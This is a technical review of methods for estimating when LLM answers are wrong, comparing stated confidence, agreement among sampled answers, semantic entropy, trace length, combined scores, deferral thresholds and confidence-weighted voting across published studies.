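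The newest models are also harder to test because they make few mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used questions from specialist medical exams. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna got so few wrong that the researchers couldn't assess how well the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Withholding Luna's answers with a probability below 0.90 removed three errors and 34 right answers in Spanish, and four errors and 41 right answers in English. A useful comparison of current models needs questions hard enough to produce at least a few hundred errors.

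Most of the single-answer comparisons used multiple-choice questions, and the free-text answers were usually a few words long, so these comparisons don't show which score would find a faulty clause in a contract, a bug in a long program or a false sentence in an otherwise accurate report. Even among exam questions, Tao and colleagues found that judged hedging had an AUROC more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology.

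## Is it worth drawing several answers?

Verbalized confidence, trace length and sequence probability need only one answer from the model. Sampling-based methods need several, and a reasoning model writes a new trace for each. If its traces average 5,000 tokens, ten answers take 50,000. The ten requests can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one, but the provider charges for all of them. Separate requests also send the prompt ten times, which adds many input tokens if it contains a long document.

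Drawing several answers is worth the extra computation only if checking whether they agree reveals errors that a score from one run would miss. This check can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Self-consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one. The name comes from a method for improving accuracy by asking the same question several times and returning the most common answer. Semantic entropy depends on the sizes of all the groups of answers, not just the largest.

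Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. It writes "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. The two wordings of Canberra mean the same thing, so the groups contain six, three and one answers. Self-consistency is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, and semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers, so the result falls between 0 and 1 for any number of answers. Here that gives 0.90 ÷ ln 10, or 0.39.

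| Sizes of the groups | Self-consistency | Entropy | Entropy ÷ ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.53 |

Self-consistency is the same for the last three rows. Entropy is highest when the four dissenting answers all differ, but a 6–4 split is closer to a tie, so entropy may not rank these cases correctly.

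For free-text answers, a small language model groups the answers by checking whether each one in a pair implies the other. That takes two checks per pair, so 10 answers need 90 checks and 20 need 380. According to *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), semantic entropy typically uses 5 to 20 answers, and generating them still takes most of the computation. For multiple-choice questions, software can group answers by option letter, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) does. Semantic entropy can also weight the groups by token probabilities, but *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each group's share of the answers can be used instead when a provider doesn't return token probabilities.

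Both measures rely on the assumption that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries, and found that it was widely true. But even when it holds across a dataset, most of the samples for an individual question can be wrong.

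### Agreement or stated confidence?

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares self-consistency with verbalized confidence in three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks. The researchers ran each model ten times on each question, recording an answer and a stated confidence each time. They then repeatedly drew sets of one, two, five or eight runs from the ten to estimate the results with fewer runs. With several runs, the verbalized score was the average confidence of the runs that gave the most common answer. They also tested an equal mix of that average and self-consistency.

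| Score | Runs | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Equal mix | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
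| Equal mix | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With the same number of runs, verbalized confidence had a higher average AUROC than self-consistency in all three subject groups. Eight runs of self-consistency beat a single run of verbalized confidence, but in the science group they raised AUROC by only 0.017 and used eight times the tokens.

Some subjects differed from the average. Self-consistency was ahead at every sample size on the AIME mathematics competition and on law, where verbalized confidence was barely better than chance. With eight runs, it also moved slightly ahead in physics and engineering.

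Combining verbalized confidence with self-consistency did much better than either score alone. With two runs, the mix beat either score with eight runs in every subject group. With two answers, self-consistency can only be 1 (they agree) or 0.5 (they don't), so it leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. If two runs agree and state confidences of 90 and 95, the mixed score is half of 1 plus half of 0.925, or 0.96. If they disagree and both state 95, the score drops to half of 0.5 plus half of 0.95, or 0.73, despite the high stated confidence. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as the mix included both scores.

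Compared with a single stated confidence, the two-run mix gained 12.9 AUROC points (on a 100-point scale) in mathematics and 6.4 in each of the other groups. The mathematics average is high largely because of AIME, which gained 23.1 points. AIME has only 60 problems, and the confidence prompt worked unusually badly on it. The other two mathematics tasks gained 6.8 and 9.0 points. The average gain across all 17 tasks was about 7.5 points.

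That is still a large improvement for one extra trace. Going from two traces to eight added another 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 points in the other groups, which is only about a third of a point per additional trace outside mathematics.

### A benchmark of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang ran 24 black-box methods on four models, using three sets of free-text questions and one of multiple-choice questions. For methods that needed repeated answers, they sampled five per question at temperature 1. The table shows AUROC for some of the methods, averaged over the four models. "Full distribution" is the prompt whose confidences must sum to 1.

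| Method | Answers or calls | Free text | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stated number | 1 | 0.722 | 0.758 |
| Full distribution | 1 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| Single stated number, averaged | 5 | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| Full distribution, averaged | 5 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| SteerConf | 5 | 0.826 | 0.765 |

Semantic entropy beat a single stated confidence on free text, but a better prompt with one call slightly outperformed semantic entropy with five answers. Adding samples helped most when each one included a stated confidence. Wang and Zhang averaged the confidences within each group of equivalent answers, then picked the answer whose group had the highest average.

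SelfCheckGPT was the best method that used only agreement, with a free-text AUROC of 0.783. It compares the answer the user will see with each of the samples. Semantic entropy may have scored lower because it measures the spread of the samples without checking whether the answer shown to the user belongs to the largest group.

On multiple-choice questions, T3 had the highest AUROC, 0.858. This method has the model explain every option before comparing them. Semantic entropy did badly on these questions, which come from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it in all five answers.

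Results also depended on the model. These are averages over the three free-text datasets:

| Model | Single stated number, 1 run | Full distribution, 1 run | Semantic entropy, 5 runs | Full distribution, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.779 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.717 | 0.809 |

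For GPT-5-mini, semantic entropy was worse than asking once for a number, and averaging five full distributions was no better than using one. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, which makes equivalent answers harder to match. The small loss from averaging comes only from CoQA, where the model got about 28 of 500 questions wrong, so the loss could easily be due to chance. On the other two datasets, averaging raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03.

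Averaging can also hurt calibration when a model is nearly always right. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini's ECE with the single stated number rose from 0.010 for one run to 0.108 for five. A few odd samples can pull the average confidence below the model's accuracy.

Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples only for Qwen3-4B. The AUROC of agreement methods generally rose with more samples, while that of verbalized methods fluctuated without rising steadily. Del's results show a smoother rise for verbalized confidence, probably because they average over three models and many more questions.

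### Ten answers against one trace

Pandey and colleagues also computed semantic entropy from ten answers for the 21 model-benchmark pairs on which they tested their single-run scores.

| Score | Runs | Mean AUROC | Mean AURAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 | 0.899 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.751 | 0.888 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.745 | 0.877 |
| Trace length | 1 | 0.696 | 0.858 |

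The nine extra runs did not improve AUROC over asking for a percentage, but semantic entropy had the best AURAC of the four methods. AURAC penalizes errors near the top of the ranking most heavily, because those answers remain in the set as the system drops less confident ones. So semantic entropy may have put fewer errors among its most confident answers, even though it ordered the rest less well. It might therefore be more useful than its AUROC suggests to a developer who plans to accept only the safest answers.

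Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.757 for the four models with full traces and 0.720 for the three with summaries. This gap is about as large as the hedge-to-verify ratio's, even though semantic entropy doesn't use the trace. Differences between the two groups of models may therefore explain much of the ratio's weaker result on summaries.

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested the entropy of five answers on two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. They extracted the final number or option letter from each response, so they didn't need another model to compare meanings. AUROC ranged from 0.643 to 0.799. Most of the information came from whether all five answers agreed, which suggests finer distinctions between kinds of disagreement add little.

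Those figures make the measure look somewhat better than it is. A quarter of the prompts asked for a particular format, such as a list with exactly three items, and for these the extracted "answer" was whether the response followed the format. The measure therefore already included a check of correctness, and its AUROC on these prompts was 0.963, compared with 0.680 on school mathematics and 0.656 on exam questions.

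### The same wrong answer every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. They generated one answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 meant the same thing. They then tested semantic entropy on four models and two datasets, separating these errors from those where the samples differed.

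AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low range for self-consistent errors follows almost directly from their definition, because an answer that never changes has zero entropy and no correct answer can have lower entropy.

The more important question is how common these errors are. As Tan and colleagues moved to larger models in the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 10 self-consistent errors and 30 inconsistent ones, and a larger model makes 10 of each. Self-consistent errors have gone from a quarter of all errors to half. If s is their share, then even a perfect agreement score has

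AUROC ceiling = 1 − s ÷ 2

because a right answer can only tie with a self-consistent error. The ceiling falls from 0.875 to 0.75, although the larger model is more accurate.

Asking the model whether its answer was right still helped with some of these errors. Tan and colleagues also scored answers by the probability the model gave to "True" in response to that question. On the self-consistent errors, this score had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, higher than semantic entropy in seven of the eight comparisons. This is one reason to combine agreement among answers with the model's own confidence.

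High agreement can be misleading even when it isn't total. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models. The 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected them, with 50 answers to each question. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, that answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate.

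The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent across runs but no more accurate. Part of this consistency came from the order of the options. Shuffling the options between runs would remove that source of false agreement without requiring more runs.

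### Reasoning makes errors more alike

GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. To test the effect of reasoning, Althoubi sampled eight answers per question from the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The collision index is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical:

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the question, and nₐ is the number of those that are a particular wrong answer, a. Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong: 12, 12, 12, 15 and 18. The three 12s contribute 3 × 2 and the single answers contribute nothing, so the index is (3 × 2) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.3. It would be 1 if all five were 12 and 0 if they were all different.

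| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. Models make fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two settings cover different questions, and the errors that remain might just be the ones a model always repeats. Althoubi checked this by using only questions with at least two wrong answers in each setting. The index still rose in nine comparisons, and the tenth had too few such questions.

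This should make agreement less useful, but it remained a strong score. With reasoning on, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.918 for the 8B model and 0.939 for the 32B model. On the four other benchmarks combined, it was 0.805 and 0.830. The AUROC of trace length was between 0.050 and 0.076 lower, but trace length needed only one answer instead of eight.

The two findings are compatible because the collision index compares wrong answers only with each other. On MATH-500 with reasoning on, two wrong answers still differed about half the time, while right answers to most questions agreed. Reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which most samples were wrong from 37% to 14%. But agreement worked slightly better with reasoning off, by 0.017 to 0.064. Del's team also found that self-consistency was weaker under long reasoning than short reasoning at equal token budgets.

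Althoubi's AUROCs are much higher than the 0.794 that Del and colleagues report for eight mathematics samples. Differences between the questions probably explain most of the gap. In Del's study, self-consistency reached 0.900 on AIME but only 0.707 on easy school problems. The few errors left on the easy problems may be mostly mistakes that the model repeats across samples or faults in the answer key, and sampling can't reveal either.

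### When the extra tokens pay off

For a reasoning model that can state its confidence, drawing a second answer is the best first step. It doubles the compute, but improves the mixed score much more than any later answer does. Drawing ten answers is easier to justify for hard mathematics with free-form answers, where wrong answers can differ in many ways. Sampling also makes the final answer slightly more accurate. On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. Weighting those votes by confidence did not reliably raise it further.

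The value of extra traces also depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a million output tokens cost $10 and each trace has 5,000 tokens. Each extra trace then costs $0.05 per question, so nine cost $0.45. If each missed error costs $100, the nine traces are worth buying when they catch at least one more error in every 222 questions than a single-run score would. A company has little reason to buy them for casual trivia questions but might for checking drug doses.

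A developer can save tokens by sampling again only when the first answer has a low stated confidence. For 1,000 questions, a second trace for each would take 5 million tokens, but one for the 300 least confident answers would take 1.5 million. However, the developer would never resample a confident mistake. Arana and colleagues instead used disagreement between answers, asking the model to reason step by step again only when its five answers varied. This took fewer tokens than repeating every question and gave comparable accuracy.

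If the main concern is a mistake that the model always repeats, the money is better spent on querying a different model than on drawing more answers from the same one. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is correct either, since Ding found that GPT-4.1 models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict.

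## Do combined scores lead to better decisions?

Combining stated confidence with agreement between two answers ranks answers better than either score alone, but it requires running the model a second time. A developer can also combine two scores from a single answer with almost no extra computation. This helps a system decide which answers to accept, but it has done much less to help it choose among several answers to the same question.

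### Adding two scores from one answer

To put stated confidence and trace length on a common scale, Devic and colleagues standardize both scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (SD). Length also has to change sign, so that a higher value means more confidence in both cases:

combined score = (confidence − mean confidence) ÷ SD of confidence + (mean length − length) ÷ SD of length

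In the five-answer example, confidence has a mean of 86 and an SD of 13.2, and length has a mean of 2,180 tokens and an SD of 2,006.

| Answer | Correct? | Standardized confidence | Standardized length, sign changed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.57 |
| B | yes | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| C | yes | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| D | no | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| E | no | −1.97 | −1.90 | −3.87 |

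All three right answers now score above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1.0, up from 0.917 for confidence and 0.833 for length. Length breaks the tie between C and D, and confidence moves B above D. The numbers in this example were chosen to produce that result, and real gains are much smaller.

The sum needs no labels, but it needs enough past responses to estimate the means and SDs. Very long traces can distort the sum. If E had 60,000 tokens instead of 6,000, the gap between A and D in standardized length would shrink from 0.70 to 0.06, and length would hardly affect the order of the other four answers. Taking the logarithm of length first would probably reduce this distortion.

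Devic and colleagues tested four reasoning models with three prompts on ten datasets, and the sum of the two scores had a higher AUROC than either score alone in 110 of the 120 cases. Adding the scores helps because they often disagree. Among OpenThinker2's answers with the same stated confidence, trace length still partly predicted which were right.

Adding two scores that rank answers in nearly the same order achieves little. For OpenThinker2, adding trace length to the count of forking tokens raised the average AUROC by only 0.001, to 0.739.

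Pandey and colleagues' full SelfDoubt score combines stated confidence with the hedge-to-verify ratio instead of length. Its mean AUROC over 21 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.790, compared with 0.775 for confidence plus length. SelfDoubt scored higher in 12 of the 21 comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). It was significantly better on full reasoning traces (0.798 against 0.766) but slightly worse on providers' summaries (0.778 against 0.788).

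The benefit of either sum varied a lot between models. These are averages over the three benchmarks:

| Model | Stated confidence | Hedge-to-verify ratio | Confidence + length | Confidence + ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.812 | 0.836 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.791 |
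| Qwen3 14B | 0.729 | 0.756 | 0.734 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.646 | 0.782 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.590 | 0.663 | 0.713 | 0.687 |

For Claude and gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence alone was about as good as the better sum. For Qwen3 4B, stated confidence was poor, and adding it to the ratio made the ranking slightly worse. A standardized sum gives both scores equal weight even when one is weak, so a developer with some labelled answers should check each score separately before adding them.

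### A rule for accepting answers

A ranking alone doesn't determine what a system should do with a particular answer. Pandey and colleagues turned their ranking into a rule that accepts an answer or defers it, for example to a person or a stronger model.

To set up the rule, a developer collects 90 unlabelled traces with stated confidences from the model. These supply the dictionaries of hedge and verification markers, along with four numbers: the mean and SD of the ratio, and the mean and SD of the confidence. The rule then handles each new answer in two steps:

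1. If the trace contains no hedge markers, accept the answer.
2. Otherwise, standardize the ratio and the confidence with the four stored numbers, add them, and accept the answer if the sum is at least 0.

Suppose the stored ratio has a mean of 1.5 and an SD of 1, and the stored confidence has a mean of 0.90 and an SD of 0.08. An answer with a ratio of 2 scores −0.5 on the ratio. If the model states 95% confidence, that adds 0.625, and the total of 0.125 is high enough for the system to accept the answer. If the model states 90% confidence, that adds 0, so the total stays at −0.5 and the system defers the answer.

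The published pseudocode seems to have a sign error. It stores the mean of the ratio but subtracts that mean from the negated ratio, which would give −3.5 here instead of −0.5. The error wouldn't change the ranking, but a threshold of 0 would defer far too many answers.

The deployed rule uses the first step only if at least four of the 90 traces have no hedge markers, which excludes Gemini. This restriction changes the first step's results only slightly, from 25.4% of answers accepted at 96.1% accuracy to 25.2% at 96.3%. Both steps together accepted 70.7% at 89.7% accuracy, 9.2 percentage points above the accuracy on all questions. For 1,000 questions, those percentages work out as follows:

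| Outcome | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no hedge markers | 252 | 243 | 9 |
| Accepted on the combined score | 455 | 391 | 64 |
| Deferred | 293 | 171 | 122 |

The rule defers 122 of the 195 wrong answers, or 63%, but also defers 171 right ones. A person who reviews the deferred answers will find errors in about 42% of them, compared with 19.5% of answers picked at random. Most of the errors that get through come from the second step, where accuracy is about 86%. A developer who needs fewer errors can raise the threshold above 0 and defer more answers.

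The combined score also had a higher AUROC on the harder cases, those with at least one hedge marker in the answer. It scored 0.757, compared with 0.725 for semantic entropy from ten answers and 0.718 for stated confidence.

Gemini was an outlier. Nearly all its responses contained hedge markers, so every answer had to go through the second step, and it had the weakest combined score of the seven models. Pandey and colleagues tested the rule only on benchmarks they describe as multiple choice, so it may not work on code, essays or long calculations.

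Unlabelled traces also can't show how accurate the model is. A sum of 0 means that an answer looks about as reliable as the model's average answer in the 90 traces, which could be 95% or 40% accurate. The 89.7% figure therefore applies to these models and benchmarks. A developer who uses the same rule for a harder task may accept a similar share of answers and get many more of them wrong.

### Weighting votes by confidence

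A system that has sampled several answers to one question can return the most common one. Confidence-weighted voting instead adds up the confidence scores for each distinct answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Althoubi tested whether weighting votes by these scores beats a plain majority vote, using eight answers per question on eight model settings and five benchmarks. Six methods each used one score as the weight, and a seventh used a fitted mixture of all six, which gave 280 combinations of method, model setting and benchmark. None beat the majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

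The weighted vote agreed with the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, for a net gain of roughly 0.2 percentage points in accuracy. The votes differed too rarely for the tests to detect an improvement this small, so the study shows that any benefit was tiny but doesn't rule one out.

Weighting votes by confidence seldom changes the winner. Suppose five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15, with a confidence of 0.90 for each 12 and 0.95 for each 15. The weighted totals are 4.5 and 2.85, so 12 still wins. For 15 to win, its average confidence would have to be more than 1.67 times that of 12, and confidence scores for answers to the same question rarely differ that much.

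*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence, but weighting votes by that confidence improved accuracy only slightly. With 16 answers to each TriviaQA question, a plain vote was right 78.59% of the time and a weighted vote 79.05%. Returning the single most confident answer was worse than either, at 77.75%. At least one of the 16 answers was right for 87.19% of the questions, so weighting achieved only about 5% of the possible gain over a plain vote.

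*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) sounds much more positive, reporting that weighted votes reduced computation by over 40% on average. This saving can be compatible with a tiny gain in accuracy, because once a vote includes many answers, each additional answer improves accuracy very little. A method that adds even a fraction of a point can therefore replace several extra answers.

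### Why a good ranking may not help a vote

Devic and colleagues compared answers to different questions. A score can do well at that and still be useless for a weighted vote, which compares answers to the same question.

Trace length has the same weakness, since it can get a high AUROC from differences in difficulty even if it is no better than chance among equally hard questions. Suppose, in a vote, that every answer to an easy question scores 0.9 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.5.

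A system that accepts only answers above 0.7 would benefit from this score because it would keep the answers to the easy question and defer those to the hard one. But a vote weighted by the score would give every answer to the hard question the same weight, so the result would be the same as in an unweighted vote.

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on four sets of difficult mathematics and science problems. They measured AUROC within each question and averaged the results. For confidence stated from 0 to 100, AUROC ranged from 0.436 to 0.606 and averaged 0.53. AUROC for this kind of confidence score often exceeds 0.7 when researchers pool different questions.

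Good calibration doesn't solve this problem either. Iwase and colleagues point out that in the 2025 study of weighted voting, the best-calibrated confidence gave the smallest improvement.

Weighting each answer by whether the model reached it again worked. Each reasoning trace was cut at 75% of its length, and the model rewrote the rest. With gpt-oss-120b on olympiad-level science problems, the model repeated its original answer 66.0% of the time when that answer was right and 22.3% of the time when it was wrong. In the version that worked best on the hardest problems, an answer that came up both times counted eight times as much as one that came up once.

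This can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. If there are only two possible answers, pairs that disagree add the same weight to both sides and cancel out, so only the repeated answers matter. Let p be the chance that the model's original answer is right. With enough samples, the weighted vote is correct if

p × 0.660 > (1 − p) × 0.223

which means that p only has to exceed about 0.25, instead of the 0.5 that a plain vote requires. This makes the method look somewhat better than it would be on the hardest questions, because models repeated their right answers less often on those.

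Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, this check averaged an AUROC of 0.69 within questions. The weighted vote typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than a plain vote to come close to the plain vote's best accuracy. Weighting helped little when the plain vote had little room to improve on a single answer.

These results are compatible with Althoubi's because the regenerated endings provide new evidence about each answer, while the weights in Althoubi's study came from answers the model had already written. But the method requires the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it, so it is practical mainly on self-hosted models.

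### Moving a mixture or a threshold to new questions

Althoubi also tested whether the mixture of six scores, fitted on MATH-500, ranked answers better than the best single score, agreement among the eight samples. Over all five benchmarks, including MATH-500, the mixture's mean AUROC was 0.0118 higher than that of agreement. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, its mean AUROC was 0.0003 lower, and it ranked answers less well than agreement in five of the eight model settings.

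This result is weaker evidence against a simple sum of confidence and length. The sum has no fitted weights that could overfit one benchmark, and it has to beat only the scores available from one answer, whereas Althoubi's mixture had to beat agreement among eight answers. The mixture also left out stated confidence, the score that added most to agreement in the two-answer mix.

Using a mixture on a different model family from the one it was fitted on causes another problem. The table gives AUROC and then ECE for such mixtures on the four new benchmarks.

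| Fitted on | Tested on Gemma 3 | Tested on Olmo 3 | Tested on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.819, 0.148 | 0.837, 0.343 | 0.728, 0.142 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.813, 0.264 | 0.870, 0.097 | 0.843, 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.806, 0.189 | 0.864, 0.097 | 0.843, 0.099 |

The mixture fitted on Gemma 3 still ranked Olmo 3's answers fairly well, but its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for Olmo 3's own mixture. The mixture fitted on Qwen3 also had an ECE of 0.097, so using another model's mixture doesn't always hurt calibration. Trace length may explain the difference. Olmo 3 wrote about seven times as many tokens as Gemma 3 on MATH-500, so a mixture fitted on Gemma 3 might assign low confidence to most of Olmo 3's answers because their traces are long by Gemma 3's standards.

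Acceptance thresholds can fail in the same way. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on MMLU exam questions and applied them to ARC, a set of school science questions. One model accepted 28.8% of the ARC answers, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was set on ARC. With the MMLU thresholds, Qwen and Gemma accepted no answers. An overly strict threshold is easy to notice, but one that is too loose on new questions lets through errors that nobody will notice unless someone checks the answers.

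Labelled examples from the new task solve this, but a handful isn't enough to guarantee an error rate. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that no more than 10% of accepted answers are wrong. Even 25 right answers out of 25 wouldn't be enough, because a model with a 10% error rate would get all 25 right about 7% of the time.

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) suggests collecting about 120 checked examples for each kind of task before relying on such a guarantee. The paper applies the guarantee to deciding when a system can safely reuse a stored result. On a dataset with a 3% error rate, the system could accept 62% of cases with 150 examples and 94% with 549, while limiting errors to 10%. On another dataset, with a 44% error rate, only a method that used information from elsewhere could accept any cases, and it accepted about 14%.

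Even with a usable threshold, a confidence score may not lead to better decisions than a simpler policy. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding that used confidence to route questions among three models of different sizes. Routing achieved an accuracy of 0.36, while always using the middle-sized model achieved 0.40. A developer should therefore compare a routing rule with each model used alone, since a good AUROC doesn't show that routing is worthwhile.

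### Training a classifier on labelled answers

Developers usually need labelled answers anyway to measure a model's accuracy on their task. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) use such labels to train a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right.

The classifier takes as inputs existing confidence scores and the model's record on similar questions. For each new question, software finds the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set and tells the classifier how similar each one is and whether the model answered it correctly. If the model got 17 of the 20 wrong, the classifier can lower its estimate even when the model states high confidence. Mbacke and colleagues train both a logistic regression, which weights and adds the inputs, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They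 keep whichever has the higher AUROC.

They tested one version that uses only the stated confidence for a single answer and the similar questions, and another that also uses agreement scores from 20 extra answers. These are the AUROCs for GPT-4.1:

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Best agreement score | Classifier, 1 answer | Classifier, 21 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
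| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

With one answer, the classifier beat stated confidence by an average of only 0.015 across GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. With 21 answers, it beat the better of stated confidence and agreement by an average of 0.032. It also removes the need to know in advance which of the two will work better, which is useful because stated confidence was far ahead of agreement on SciQ and far behind it on SimpleQA.

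The classifier improved calibration more than ranking. On Natural Questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.322, and the one-answer classifier reduced it to 0.025. Rescaling the stated confidence with one fitted number did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.016. On SimpleQA, rescaling reduced the ECE only from 0.325 to 0.183, while the one-answer classifier reduced it to 0.088 and the 21-answer classifier to 0.040. A developer should try rescaling first and use a classifier if the ECE is still too high.

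A combined score trained on labels should be compared with single scores that have access to the same labels. Otherwise, some of the improvement from using labels could be mistaken for an improvement from combining scores. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison. It trains a random forest on stated confidence, agreement and other scores to predict whether students' answers are correct, and it applies the same calibration procedure to each single score.

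Mbacke and colleagues used between 4,326 and 10,000 labelled questions per dataset, divided among training, reference and test sets, but didn't test how few would be enough. Ma and colleagues often needed only about 50 labels to calibrate a single score, but the classifier from Mbacke and colleagues has more than 40 inputs, and its reference set must be large enough to contain questions similar to each new one. A logistic regression that uses only stated confidence and trace length has three numbers to fit, so a few hundred labels would probably be enough, though none of these studies tested that.

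Each dataset also needed its own classifier. If users start asking about a new subject, the 20 nearest questions may not be very similar, and the model's record on them may not be a good guide to its chance of being right. A developer could use the similarity values to find questions without close matches, send them to a person, and add the checked answers to the reference set.
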